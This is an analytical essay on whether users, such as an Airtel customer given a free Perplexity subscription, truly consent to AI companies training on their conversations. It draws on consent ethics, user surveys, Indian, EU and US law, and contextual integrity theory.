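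American surveys suggest that people know less about their own assistant than about the practice in general. Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed 1,999 users and found that roughly 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant trained on their chats. Users who knew were more likely to protect themselves, while being worried made much less difference. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* surveyed 1,944 American adults in the same month and found that 53 per cent did not know or were unsure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo markets a rival service on its privacy, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but its figure is close to Zou's. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen's *From Awareness to Practice* (2026) found that 267 American users, recruited through social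 media and acquaintances, seldom read privacy policies and knew little about them.

Technical education helps less than one might expect. Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, studied 41 people, mostly students and staff from computer science. Each talked to a purpose-built chatbot about a harmless topic, filled in a form on another, and then answered questions about privacy. About 90 per cent took some precaution online, but 29 per cent took none with chatbots. Asked why sharing information with a chatbot might be risky, only 11 people mentioned that chatbots store and use it. More participants probably knew this, since people don't write down everything they know in reply to an open question. Even so, Ive and colleagues regard the group's awareness as close to an upper limit.

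*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 18 American women who had asked AI assistants about sexual and reproductive health. All 18 were unsure about some part of how companies handle data, yet 15 believed that a company would probably keep copies of anything they deleted. They had no way to check their suspicions, which leaves a person unable to weigh one company's terms against another's.

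The tailor in Nagpur, who had never used an assistant, probably knew less than any of these groups. She might have heard that AI "learns from people", but she probably did not know Perplexity's default or that training cannot be undone, and she probably could not have found the switch behind its misleading label. Faden and Beauchamp's standard requires her to know these facts because they would affect her decision, though it does not require technical knowledge.

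### She could refuse the subscription, but nobody asked about training

Nobody forced her to accept. Faden and Beauchamp define coercion as a credible threat of harm that a person cannot reasonably resist, and a free subscription involves no such threat. If she had ignored it, her calls and mobile data would have worked as before. She could also have kept the subscription and opted out of the training, since Perplexity says its core features still work for people who do. In this respect the Airtel offer is better than Jio's. A Jio customer who switches off Keep Activity loses her saved history and Gemini's connection to her email, which comes closer to conditionality, making a service depend on consent to a data use that the service does not need.

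A person can only refuse something they know about, though. The tailor tapped "Claim Now" because she wanted the subscription, and she did not know the training switch existed. She therefore did not leave it on intentionally, so on Faden and Beauchamp's account she authorised nothing by doing so.

Silence sometimes does count as consent, as companies that rely on defaults could point out. If the chair of a meeting proposes moving it to Tuesday and nobody objects, everyone has agreed. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons set out the conditions under which silence counts as consent. People must know that someone is seeking their consent and have a reasonable period in which to object, and objecting must be easy and have no serious drawbacks. Perplexity's opt-out has few drawbacks and is fairly easy for a person who knows where it is. But most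 users don't meet the first condition, because Perplexity doesn't ask them openly, as the chair did. The argument would succeed for the minority who know about the switch and choose to leave it on.

Specificity raises a similar difficulty. When the tailor opened the account, she agreed to Perplexity's terms as a whole, which cover replying to her, keeping records, developing products and training models. She certainly agreed to let the company process her question about blood sugar to answer it, but that agreement does not extend to training a model, which is a different act.

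Some writers want consent to cover much more than this. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which people who consent to training help to build systems that may later predict things about them or narrow their choices. Its example is a retailer that inferred a teenager's pregnancy from her shopping and sent advertisements that her family saw. The worry is reasonable, but nobody can foresee every system that a company might build, and if consent required that, nobody could agree to medical research either. Manson and O'Neill's requirement is more modest, and companies could meet it with a plain question such as "May we use your conversations to train future models?"

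The tailor can easily withdraw from the service but only partly from the training, because Perplexity will not remove data it has already collected for that purpose. An irreversible choice can still be valid, as when people donate blood or give a newspaper interview knowing they cannot take it back. But it calls for clearer warning than a reversible one, and here most people have the wrong impression or none at all. In Malki and colleagues' survey, just over half of the participants believed that deleting their chats would eventually remove what the model had learned from them. A customer who believes this will treat claiming an assistant as a trial, because she expects to be able to undo it.

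### When the assistant comes with the phone or belongs to the operator

Deutsche Telekom's T Phone 3 has Perplexity's assistant built in, so its owner doesn't redeem an offer to get it. She deliberately buys a phone, but that purchase can't authorise training on conversations she has not yet thought of having. Any consent has to come later, when she first opens the assistant or signs in. If a clear question appears on the screen at that point, she may be better informed than the Airtel customer, whose attention was on redeeming an offer. If the assistant starts when she presses a button, she has given less consent than the tailor, who at least decided to open an account. The phone may also pass to a child or a parent who took no part in the purchase.

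An assistant already on a phone can gain new powers without a new decision by the owner. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) criticises a July 2025 update that gave Gemini access to phone, messaging and WhatsApp functions on Android phones, whether or not the owner had left Gemini's activity setting on. The update let people place calls through Gemini without saving their chats, which some will have welcomed. But it also connected Gemini to the messages of people who had turned the setting off to limit Gemini's role on their phones, a choice they had made when it could do less.

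An operator's own assistant, such as SK Telecom's A., is better on disclosure in one respect, because the company the customer trusts with her question is the one that receives it. But SK Telecom also knows her number, her bills and where her phone connects to the network, so the same permission covers a fuller record than it would at Perplexity. Leaving is also harder, since she may have to change her phone contract, while a Perplexity user only has to close an account.

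A. also summarises phone calls, and the customer's consent alone cannot authorise that. A waiver, in Manson and O'Neill's sense, sets aside a claim that belongs to the person waiving it. She can permit SK Telecom to process her own half of the call, but not her friend's half. Likewise, the tailor typed the questions about her father's blood sugar and her brother's loan herself, but she cannot waive their claims over that information.

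### The case that she did consent

Defenders of these offers have good arguments. The offer is optional, and a customer who ignores it loses nothing. Someone who signs up on Perplexity's own website gets the same policies, default and switch, so if her agreement counts as consent, the Airtel customer's should too. The subscription is also worth having, and many Airtel customers would realistically have gone without it otherwise. Mohit Chawdhry, the policy specialist interviewed by The Secretariat, called the deal "neither a revolution nor a trap — just marketing".

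There is also a moral point in their favour. A critic who accepts consent from a well-paid engineer who buys Perplexity Pro, but not from a tailor who gets it free, seems to be saying that poorer people can't decide for themselves what their data is worth. Solove's warning about overriding people's choices applies especially to those who have fewer choices.

The first argument is a good answer to anyone who calls the offer coercive. It matters less for training, because ignoring the offer and refusing the training are separate decisions, and the customer was asked to make only the first. The subscription's value is a good reason for Airtel to offer it and for the tailor to accept it. But she would get the same value with training off, so the benefit cannot explain why it was on. A company might reply that training data funds the free year. Perplexity has not said so, and it had other reasons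 to want millions of new users. If it did regard the conversations as payment, it could have told customers so.

The comparison with direct sign-up is the most useful of these arguments because it shows that most of the problems come from online consent in general. People who sign up on Perplexity's website also leave the terms unread, accept training by default, agree to many uses at once and cannot withdraw data the company has already collected. The engineer's consent to training is therefore also doubtful, and rejecting the tailor's does not single out the poor. Abolishing bundles would not fix any of these problems.

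The bundle may still matter, because two people can agree to identical terms in circumstances that make one of them much less likely to notice what the terms say.

### What the bundle adds

A zero price changes how people decide. In *Zero as a Special Price* (2007), Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely offered people a fine chocolate and a cheaper, ordinary one. When they cut both prices by a cent, which made the ordinary chocolate free, many people switched to it, although the difference in price was the same as before. People seem to treat a free thing as having no downside. A customer about to pay the usual Rs 17,000 for Perplexity Pro would have a reason to look around first, and might come across the data terms. The free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini have the same effect, but a bundle extends it to a product that people would otherwise have had to think about buying.

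The operator also lends the provider its reputation. Zou found that 60 per cent of American users who knew of Gemini but had not used it ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, as did 54 per cent of the equivalent group for ChatGPT. Claude, from a less familiar company, scored 41 per cent among people who had not used it and 76 per cent among those who had. Lesser-known companies seem to earn trust mainly through use. Perplexity was even less well known, and fewer than half of the American users in Zou's survey had heard of it. Customers in India were introduced to it in a message from a company they had been paying for years.

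Trust may also make people less guarded. Ive and colleagues promised participants that their conversations would stay on the researchers' own machines and go to no outside AI company, and people who had described careful habits often dropped them. That promise was true, but a customer who relaxes because Airtel recommended the assistant is relying on something Airtel never promised, since it describes Perplexity as an independent company. She has some reason for her trust, because an operator has its own reputation to protect and good reason to choose partners carefully. But nobody has compared what people disclose after arriving through an operator and after signing up directly, so the size of this effect is unknown.

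Airtel also put the assistant in the part of its app where customers collect streaming subscriptions, and used the same language of claiming and redeeming. A customer who has already claimed a film service expects another company's product, free for a time, with a possible charge at the end. So she checks for the charge, as the technology press did. But a film service collects a record of what she watches, while an assistant collects what she tells it about her father's health and her brother's debts. Nothing in Airtel's presentation would have prompted her to think about that difference.

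The risk of losing the subscription on leaving the plan affects consent more indirectly than directly. It pressures a customer to stay with Airtel or Jio, but it doesn't pressure her to allow training, because she can switch training off without endangering either the plan or the subscription. If she stays for the full twelve or eighteen months, however, she will build up a longer log, and as Zou notes, saved history, preferences and files make it harder to move to another assistant. A customer who learns about training in the tenth month has more to lose by leaving than she had when she accepted.

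Bundles also bring in many people who have never used an assistant, and evidence suggests that newcomers are the least prepared. In Malki and colleagues' survey, people who used several assistants were more likely to have heard of training and far more likely to have opted out. Only 15 people had opted out, however, so the size of that difference is uncertain. Gumusel and colleagues found that frequent users were more likely to manage their privacy settings. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 users of AI assistants and found that mistaken ideas of how the technology works kept people from seeing the risks. One common mistake was thinking that ChatGPT works like a search engine. Perplexity presents itself as a search assistant, so new users could easily bring the habits and expectations of searching to it.

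When the owner of a small firm claims the offer for the staff, an employee who asks the assistant about a pay dispute has not accepted anything from Airtel. The employee may also feel less free than a private customer to decline a tool the owner has chosen. Richards and Hartzog's category of coerced consent fits this case better than it fits the tailor's.

Most of what the bundle adds comes from how operators present the offer, which they could change. An Airtel customer taps "Claim Now" and then "Proceed" before she leaves the app, and a sentence on either screen about AI training would reach her as she decides. In a small experiment, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, 2026) gave ten computer science students office-style tasks on a simulated ChatGPT. In one session, the students mostly concentrated on the tasks and showed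 little concern for privacy. In the other, a panel with a shortcut to the training opt-out appeared whenever they tried to send personal details such as a name or an address, and more of them used the opt-out. Ten students working with invented details cannot show how millions of customers would behave, but the opt-out was the same in both sessions and only its visibility changed.

Providers may have a commercial reason to keep the choice out of sight. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a study of emotional conversations with chatbots, found that the training opt-out made people feel less protected than any other control did, partly because seeing it alerted them to the training. Some participants also doubted that it worked, and objected that companies were profiting from their vulnerability "for free". If Airtel had put a sentence about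 training next to "Claim Now", some customers would probably have opted out and others would have left the offer alone.

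## What does the law say about consent tied to another service?

A law could require companies to include the sentence about training that Airtel left out beside "Claim Now". India, where operators made the largest offers, has passed a law that comes close to this, but its consent rules take effect only in May 2027, four months after the last of Airtel's free years ends. European law already applies and is strict about consent, but it lets companies use personal data without consent in some circumstances. American courts mostly ask whether the customer accepted a contract.

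### India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act

Under section 6 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act 2023, consent must be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous" and given through a clear affirmative action. Consent covers only the personal data needed for the stated purpose. *Lawful Processing and Consent under DPDP Act 2023*, a guide from the legal publisher Taxmann, treats all five qualities as essential, so consent that lacks any of them is invalid. If anyone disputes the consent in a proceeding, the company must prove it.

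The Act includes an example, which ICAI's *Consent* reproduces for India's chartered accountants. A woman downloads a telemedicine app, which asks for consent to process her data for telemedicine services and to access her phone's contact list. She agrees to both. The app doesn't need her contacts to provide telemedicine services, so her consent covers only the processing of her data for those services.

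Training is a harder case than the contact list, which the telemedicine app did not need to provide its service. An AI assistant does need the customer's question in order to answer it, and training then uses the same words for a second purpose. If Perplexity named training as a separate purpose and asked for consent to it, the conversations would clearly be necessary for that purpose. The customer's protection would then depend largely on the word "unconditional", which the Act does not define. The natural reading is that a company may not withhold a service from someone who refuses an extra use of her data.

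On that reading, Airtel's offer would pass, because a customer keeps her subscription and its core features with training switched off. Jio's is more doubtful, since a Gemini user who turns off Keep Activity loses her saved history. Both offers would probably fail the requirement for an affirmative action, since the only action the customer takes is opening an account.

Rule 3 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, which the government issued in November 2025, requires a company to give a subscriber a notice before she consents. The notice must make sense without the company's other documents, itemise the data, state each purpose and include a link through which she can withdraw consent about as easily as she gave it. A link to a general privacy policy or a switch labelled "AI data retention" would probably not be enough.

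Companies may also process data without consent for the "legitimate uses" listed in section 7. *FAQs on Consent Management*, published by the Indian data security industry body DSCI, describes these as narrow exceptions, such as emergencies and legal obligations, that do not apply to most routine uses. The exception most helpful to an AI provider covers data that a person volunteers for a stated purpose without objecting to its use. The Act's example is a customer who gives a pharmacy her details and asks for a receipt by text message. Perplexity could argue that its users volunteer their questions in the same way. But the tailor in Nagpur typed in her father's blood sugar readings to find out what they meant, and a court would have to read the exception very broadly to cover training. The Act also exempts research and statistical work that leads to no decision about the individual. That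 may be a better argument for providers, though no court has decided whether commercial training counts as research.

According to KPMG's *Decoding the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023* (2023), the Act covers data processing outside India if it is connected with offering goods or services within the country. That applies to both Perplexity and Google. The Act's highest penalty, Rs 250 crore (2.5 billion rupees), is for failing to secure data, while the maximum for defective consent is Rs 50 crore.

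### What is in force in December 2026

The government is bringing the Act into force in three stages. Taxmann's *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025* and Rijo's *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (2026) describe these stages in detail.

| Start | What begins |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board, powers to make rules |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of "consent managers", and the Board's power to inquire into breaches of their registration conditions |
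| 13 May 2027 | Consent, notices, withdrawal, breach reporting and penalties |

In December 2026, Indian customers cannot yet rely on section 6's standard of consent, and the Board that will enforce it has no chairperson or members. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026, but an official told Hindustan Times that it had not finalised the appointments by 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Courts were already sending litigants to the Board by August, according to Chaudhary's *India's Data Protection Board* (2026).

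The Supreme Court is also hearing a challenge to parts of the Act. Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) reported that in October the court agreed to consider suspending the disputed provisions and set a hearing for 17 November. The argument was about press freedom, so the case will probably not change the rules on consent.

An older law partly fills this gap. Section 43A of the Information Technology Act and its 2011 rules require written consent before a company collects sensitive data such as health or financial information. The new Act will repeal that section, but Taxmann does not list the repeal among the provisions in force. The government said in 2011 that the rules apply to companies located in India, so they probably bind Airtel and Jio but not Perplexity's American company, which holds the conversations.

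The tailor claimed her subscription in August 2025, and her free year ended nine months before section 6 takes effect on 13 May 2027. Only Jio customers who claimed theirs after mid-November 2025 will still have a bundled subscription then. But the providers will still hold the conversations, and they will need a lawful ground to train on them after that date.

Companies must also send a notice to people who consented before the Act started, and may then keep using their data until they withdraw consent, as TaxGuru explains. No court has decided what happens if the earlier "consent" was a default that the customer never noticed. If it did not count as consent, the provider would have to ask the customer for consent. The Act contains no rule about models that a company has already trained.

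When the telecom regulator consulted on privacy in 2017, Bharti Airtel argued for stricter consent than its customers got. It said companies should use or share identifiable data "only with the explicit consent of the customer", though it thought "overarching consent" to a service was enough for anonymised data. It complained that apps capture a lot of customer data without fully explaining how they use it, and it wanted a tool that let people track and change every consent they had given.

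The new consent managers come close to that tool. Rijo describes them as registered companies that let a person give, review and withdraw consent for many services in one place, and that owe their duties to her, not the services. People will be able to use them from May 2027. Airtel can fairly answer that Perplexity, not Airtel, collects the conversations. But Airtel's 2017 submission asked for operators and everyone else on the internet to follow the same rules, so by Airtel's own standard Perplexity should have asked for explicit consent.

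### The WhatsApp case

Indian authorities have already used competition law, which is fully in force, to deal with a company that made data sharing a condition of its service.

In August 2016, WhatsApp changed its privacy policy to allow more data sharing with its owner, Meta, and gave existing users 30 days to opt out of having their account information used for Meta's advertising and products. The Delhi High Court rejected a challenge to the change, holding that users had voluntarily entered a private contract and that anyone who objected could delete their account. Under that reasoning, an Airtel customer who accepted Perplexity's terms would have little basis for complaint.

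In January 2021 WhatsApp told users that they "need to accept these updates to continue using WhatsApp", this time without an opt-out. It moved the deadline from February to May, then announced that nobody would lose an account for refusing. By that time 264.5 million people had accepted, or 61 per cent of daily users. WhatsApp instead cited the share of registered users, 43 per cent, and argued that such a low rate showed users had not been compelled.

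The Competition Commission of India fined the companies Rs 213.14 crore in November 2024 for abusing a dominant position, and barred WhatsApp from sharing user data with Meta for advertising for five years. Defending the order on appeal, the commission argued that users' consent was not voluntary, because people cannot easily leave a service that everyone they know uses. It also argued that the consent was not informed, because the policy described the data in open-ended terms such as "includes" and "for example".

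In *Meta Platforms Inc vs Competition Commission Of India & Ors* (2025), the appeal tribunal agreed that WhatsApp had imposed an unfair condition and upheld the fine, but removed the five-year ban. It also upheld two directions relevant to bundled services. WhatsApp may not make access depend on sharing data for purposes other than providing WhatsApp. It must also use a prominent in-app notification to tell all Indian users that they can opt out, and let them change their choice later in the settings. In December 2025 the tribunal clarified that this choice also covers data used for advertising, according to Fox Mandal's *WhatsApp to comply with data sharing directions main case still before SC*.

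Both sides went to the Supreme Court. In February 2026 the judges called the policy a "decent way" of stealing private data and threatened to dismiss the companies' appeal, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC comes down heavily on WhatsApp and Meta*. Later that month WhatsApp and Meta withdrew their requests to suspend the directions and promised to comply by 16 March, according to the court's order in *Meta Platforms, Inc versus Competition Commission of India & Ors* (2026). The court had still not decided WhatsApp's appeal on its policy or the commission's attempt to restore the five-year ban, according to Thyagarajan's *WhatsApp tells Supreme Court it will implement CCI order*.

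An Airtel customer could not use this case directly. It applies to dominant companies, and Perplexity had 22 million monthly users in India in October 2025, compared with the 594.5 million people who had accepted WhatsApp's policy by March 2023. Google is much larger, but someone would first have to show that it dominates a market that includes AI assistants. Perplexity also never made training a condition of the subscription.

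The commission's remedy is more relevant here than the violation it found. Even after finding an unfair condition, it accepted an opt-out instead of requiring opt-in, provided that WhatsApp announced the opt-out prominently. Perplexity offers an opt-out setting, but its listed steps for claiming the offer don't include such an announcement.

### Consent in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines consent in Article 4(11) as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove consent, keep the request distinct from other matters, and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Under Article 7(4), anyone judging whether consent is freely given must take "utmost account" of whether a service is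 conditional on consent to a use of data that the service does not need.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained this rule in its 2020 guidelines on consent. One example is a photo-editing app that people can use only if they turn on location tracking and allow the company to use the data for advertising. Neither is necessary for editing photos, so the consent is not freely given. The board also rejects the argument that consent is freely given because people could go to a competitor.

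The board does allow some incentives. In another example, a fashion retailer sends its newsletter subscribers general discounts and asks to track their shopping preferences so it can tailor the offers. A subscriber who later withdraws consent goes back to the general discounts, and the board doesn't regard that as a penalty.

A free assistant might count as an incentive of this kind. An operator could offer it in return for consent to training, and a customer who refused would keep her phone service but not get the assistant. But the board also requires that people can withdraw consent without cost, and a customer who would lose a subscription worth about €200 a year by withdrawing would have a good argument that it costs her something. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not decided how to distinguish a permitted incentive from such a cost.

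The EU's Court of Justice came close to ruling on tied consent in the 2019 *Planet49* case. A German company ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing advertising cookies. The court held that a pre-ticked box does not produce consent, because nobody can tell whether a person who left it ticked had even read it. To enter the lottery, people also had to agree to advertising from the company's sponsors, but the court did not decide whether that was lawful because the German court had not asked. An answer would have been useful here, since a lottery entry in return for consent to advertising resembles a free subscription in return for consent to training.

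*Orange România* (2020) concerned a phone plan. The Romanian operator kept copies of customers' identity documents, and its contracts stated that the customer had agreed to this. Sales staff had ticked the consent box before the customer signed. People who objected could still get a contract, but Orange had them sign an extra form recording their refusal. The court held that a signature on such a contract does not prove consent when the company has ticked the box itself. It also doubted the consent because the contract might have misled customers into thinking they could not refuse, and because the extra form made refusing harder than accepting.

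Both judgments bear closely on a European version of the Airtel offer, such as Deutsche Telekom's eighteen months of Perplexity Pro. A training setting that is on by default works like a pre-ticked box. As with Orange's form, refusing takes more effort than accepting, because the customer has to find the setting and turn it off. So it is reasonably clear that a provider cannot treat this as consent in the EU. Britain kept the same definition of consent after leaving the EU, so O2's offer there raises the same difficulty.

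A provider could argue that it needs to train on the conversations to fulfil its contract. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice accepted this argument only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service the customer contracted for. Perplexity would struggle to call training indispensable, since it says its core features work without such training.

That case began when the German competition authority prohibited Meta from combining data about people's activity outside Facebook with their Facebook accounts unless they consented. The court held that a company's dominance does not by itself make consent invalid, but is an important reason to doubt that the consent is free. Users must be able to refuse each unnecessary use of their data without giving up the service. The company may, "if necessary", charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version.

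Companies have since argued about that fee. The board concluded in April 2024 that large platforms will usually not get valid consent if the only options they offer are paying or accepting behavioural advertising. A provider that charged customers for an assistant unless they let it use their data for training would face a similar objection, though the board was writing about large platforms and it is unclear whether Perplexity would count as one.

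### Training without consent in the European Union

Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. Another is legitimate interests, which a company may rely on if it needs the data for a lawful aim and the person's interests and rights do not outweigh that aim. The company doesn't have to ask first, but people have a right to object. AI training that is on by default, with a switch to turn it off, therefore fits legitimate interests much better than consent. Meta relied on legitimate interests in 2025, when it began training on European adults' public posts and their exchanges with its assistant.

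In December 2024, at the request of the Irish regulator, the board explained in Opinion 28/2024 how the test applies to AI models. It accepted that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest. The company must then show that it needs the personal data and could not reach the same result by less intrusive means. Finally, it must weigh its interest against the effect on people. The board put much emphasis on what those people could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company, the nature of the service and what the company had told them. Safeguards such as removing identifiers or offering an easy way to object can decide the outcome in the company's favour.

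Providers have a reasonable case under this test because customers deal with them directly, many people have heard that companies train on chats, and better answers are a real benefit. But the chats are private, and nothing in an Airtel-type offer leads the customer to expect training. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* the court also doubted that "product improvement" could justify Meta's processing, given its scale and because users could not reasonably expect it. The outcome for a bundled assistant would probably depend on whether the company told customers about training and let them object before it used their conversations.

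Article 9 prohibits processing information in a log about health, religious beliefs and similar matters unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one. Using the tailor's question about her father's blood sugar would require his explicit consent or another exception. The board's opinion did not address this problem. Companies could try to filter out such material before training, but Zaman and Hoque found health information in about one in five ChatGPT conversations, which suggests there would be a lot to remove.

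National courts have offered only partial guidance. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training AI on user data. On a preliminary review, the court accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. The ruling is a weak precedent for private conversations because it concerned posts that people had already made public.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws that would settle part of the question. The GDPR would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, subject to the same balancing and to an unconditional right to object. The package would also allow some leftover sensitive data in training sets if the company had tried to keep it out. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree before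 the law changes, and the proposal was still under discussion in early 2026. The 2024 opinion therefore probably remains the best guide. The first change would mostly confirm what the board had already accepted, while the exception for sensitive data would change more.

The operator may also share responsibility. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice held that an online shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its site was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, though not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. Deutsche Telekom, which built Perplexity's assistant into a phone, might be in a similar position and have to inform customers itself. Airtel's arrangement is less similar because it only sends customers to another company's sign-up page. No court has applied the ruling to either arrangement.

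### Consent as contract in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires a legal ground for each use of personal data. A company may usually train on conversations unless a specific law forbids it, such as one against wiretapping or unfair business practices. Consent matters mainly as a defence, when a company is sued and argues that the user agreed.

A ChatGPT user is suing OpenAI in the Southern District of California, alleging that it disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. In August 2026, OpenAI argued to Judge Marilyn Huff that all the claims fail because the user consented to its terms of use and privacy policy, which "expressly inform users" that it may disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The users who are suing over human review of their chats will probably face the same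 defence.

American courts can hold people to terms they haven't read, but they consider how the company presented those terms. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the federal appeals court for California and other western states required reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and an action that unambiguously shows agreement. The court refused to enforce terms that a website had mentioned in small grey type near a large button.

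In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), the same court considered what such an agreement covers. Google had defended collecting data from Chrome users by relying on its general privacy policy. The appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge should have asked whether a reasonable person reading Google's disclosures would have understood that they were agreeing to that particular collection. A reasonable person reading a policy that provides for "improving services" might not understand that they were agreeing to have their chats used for training, and would be even less likely to understand that contractors could read the chats.

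California's privacy statute defines consent much as the GDPR does and states that accepting general terms of use does not count. But it requires consent for only a few uses of data and otherwise relies on opt-outs, so the strict definition seldom applies.

### Children who accept the terms

In California, a minor can generally cancel a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, and some minors' contracts are void from the start. A company that relies on a child's acceptance of its terms may therefore have no consent. Separately, the federal children's privacy law, COPPA, requires an online service to get verified permission from a parent before knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13.

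On 13 October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action, *Doe v. OpenAI*, in federal court in California over OpenAI's collection of children's data (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI extracted sensitive data from millions of young users "without valid consent" and trained its models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. The next day, eight state attorneys general also sued. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, but Bernard and Hendrix report that they also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent and without adequately checking users' ages.

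OpenAI can reasonably answer part of this by saying that it can't get a parent's permission for a child who claims to be an adult. The plaintiffs can reply that a company that chooses to train on chats by default should bear the risk of not knowing who is typing. This matters for bundles because an adult signs the contract for a family's phone plan, but a fifteen-year-old may use the assistant that comes with it. The parent's agreement with the operator doesn't permit the provider to train on the child's conversations. From May 2027, India's Act will require a parent's verifiable consent for everyone under 18.

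### AT&T's surcharge for privacy

In the closest American precedent in telecoms, customers paid more if they refused tracking. In 2013 AT&T began selling GigaPower, a fast fibre broadband service, first in Austin, Texas. It cost $70 a month for customers who joined a programme called Internet Preferences, under which AT&T tracked the pages they visited and the terms they searched for to show them advertisements. Customers who refused paid $99. AT&T called the cheaper price a discount, while critics called the difference a fee for privacy. The company ended the programme in 2016, before any court had ruled on it.

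In October 2016 the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, adopted privacy rules for internet providers. The rules barred providers from refusing service to customers who would not consent to the use of their data, and required clear disclosure and opt-in consent for discounts like AT&T's. Congress repealed the rules in 2017, before most of them had taken effect. California later allowed companies to offer such price differences if they are reasonably related to the value of the data.

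AT&T charged customers $29 a month to refuse, while a Perplexity user can refuse for free, so Airtel's offer is much easier on people who refuse. But AT&T made the price of privacy part of choosing a plan, which gave customers a reason to ask what the extra money bought, a prompt that Airtel customers don't get.

An American operator could probably copy the basic form of Airtel's offer lawfully for adults. A customer who signed up on the provider's page under a clearly displayed notice would normally have accepted the terms, and the free subscription would not invalidate her acceptance. No court has decided whether clicking to accept while redeeming a phone company's gift gives a reasonable person notice that another company will train on what she writes. Under *Calhoun*, her lawyers could show the judge the operator's screens, which she actually read, along with the provider's policy.

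## What does contextual integrity imply for training on conversation logs?

American judges mostly ask whether a customer accepted the terms, while Indian and European law set conditions that consent must meet. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity starts instead with where the information goes and what people in that setting expect to happen to it. On this view, consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a flow of information to be proper.

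*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed the theory to explain what is wrong with public surveillance, such as security cameras and shoppers' loyalty cards. Older accounts of privacy protected secrets and private places, so they offered little help with facts people reveal in public. Nissenbaum drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who had argued that each sphere of social life has its own principles for distributing goods, and applied a similar idea to information. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a medical setting, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not of one's salary.

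Nissenbaum set out the full theory in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). In extracts posted online by Internet2, an American university networking consortium, she describes privacy as a right to live in a world that mostly meets our expectations about how personal information flows, rather than a right to control information or keep it from others. Each social setting, or "context", shapes those expectations through its roles, activities, norms and purposes. Health care, for instance, has patients and nurses, examinations and blood tests, a norm of confidentiality, and the purpose of curing disease and relieving pain. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she wrote that purposes make a setting what it is and that she had earlier given them too little emphasis.

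Five parameters describe any flow of information:

- the subject, the person whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the information type, such as symptoms, school grades or votes;
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes on.

Contextual integrity identifies senders and recipients by their roles, such as doctor, employer or friend. Transmission principles include confidentiality, need, reciprocity, legal compulsion, notice, consent and sale. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, gives the example of patients who accept that their doctor may share their details with a specialist but would be dismayed to learn that the doctor had sold those details to a marketing company. The two cases differ only in the recipient and the transmission principle.

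### A norm written as a formula

Computer scientists have translated parts of the theory into logic, so that software can check whether recorded transfers of information follow a rule. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2006) expressed norms in terms of who sends information about whom, what people did before the transfer and what they must do afterwards. They found that this could express much of American privacy law on health, finance and children.

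Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, give a simplified rule modelled on HIPAA, the American health privacy law. A hospital or similar body may send someone's health information to another body only if the recipient is that person's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the person has already consented. With simpler symbols than theirs, the rule is:

```
Sends(s, r, m, t) ∧ About(m, p, k)  →
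      ¬ HealthInfo(k)
   ∨  ( DoctorOf(r, p, t) ∧ ForTreatment(m) )
   ∨  ∃u ( u < t ∧ Agreed(p, s, r, k, u) )
```

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", the arrow means "only if", and ∃ means "there is". The line before the arrow describes a sender s who, at time t, sends a recipient r a message m containing information of kind k about a person p. When this happens, at least one of the three lines after the arrow must be true: the information is not health information, r is p's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or p agreed to this transfer at an earlier time u.

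Suppose a clinic sends a patient's notes to an AI company for training. Because the notes are health information and the company is not her doctor, the rule would allow this only if she had already consented. But the rule applies to hospitals and similar bodies, so it doesn't cover the same facts when she types them into an assistant herself.

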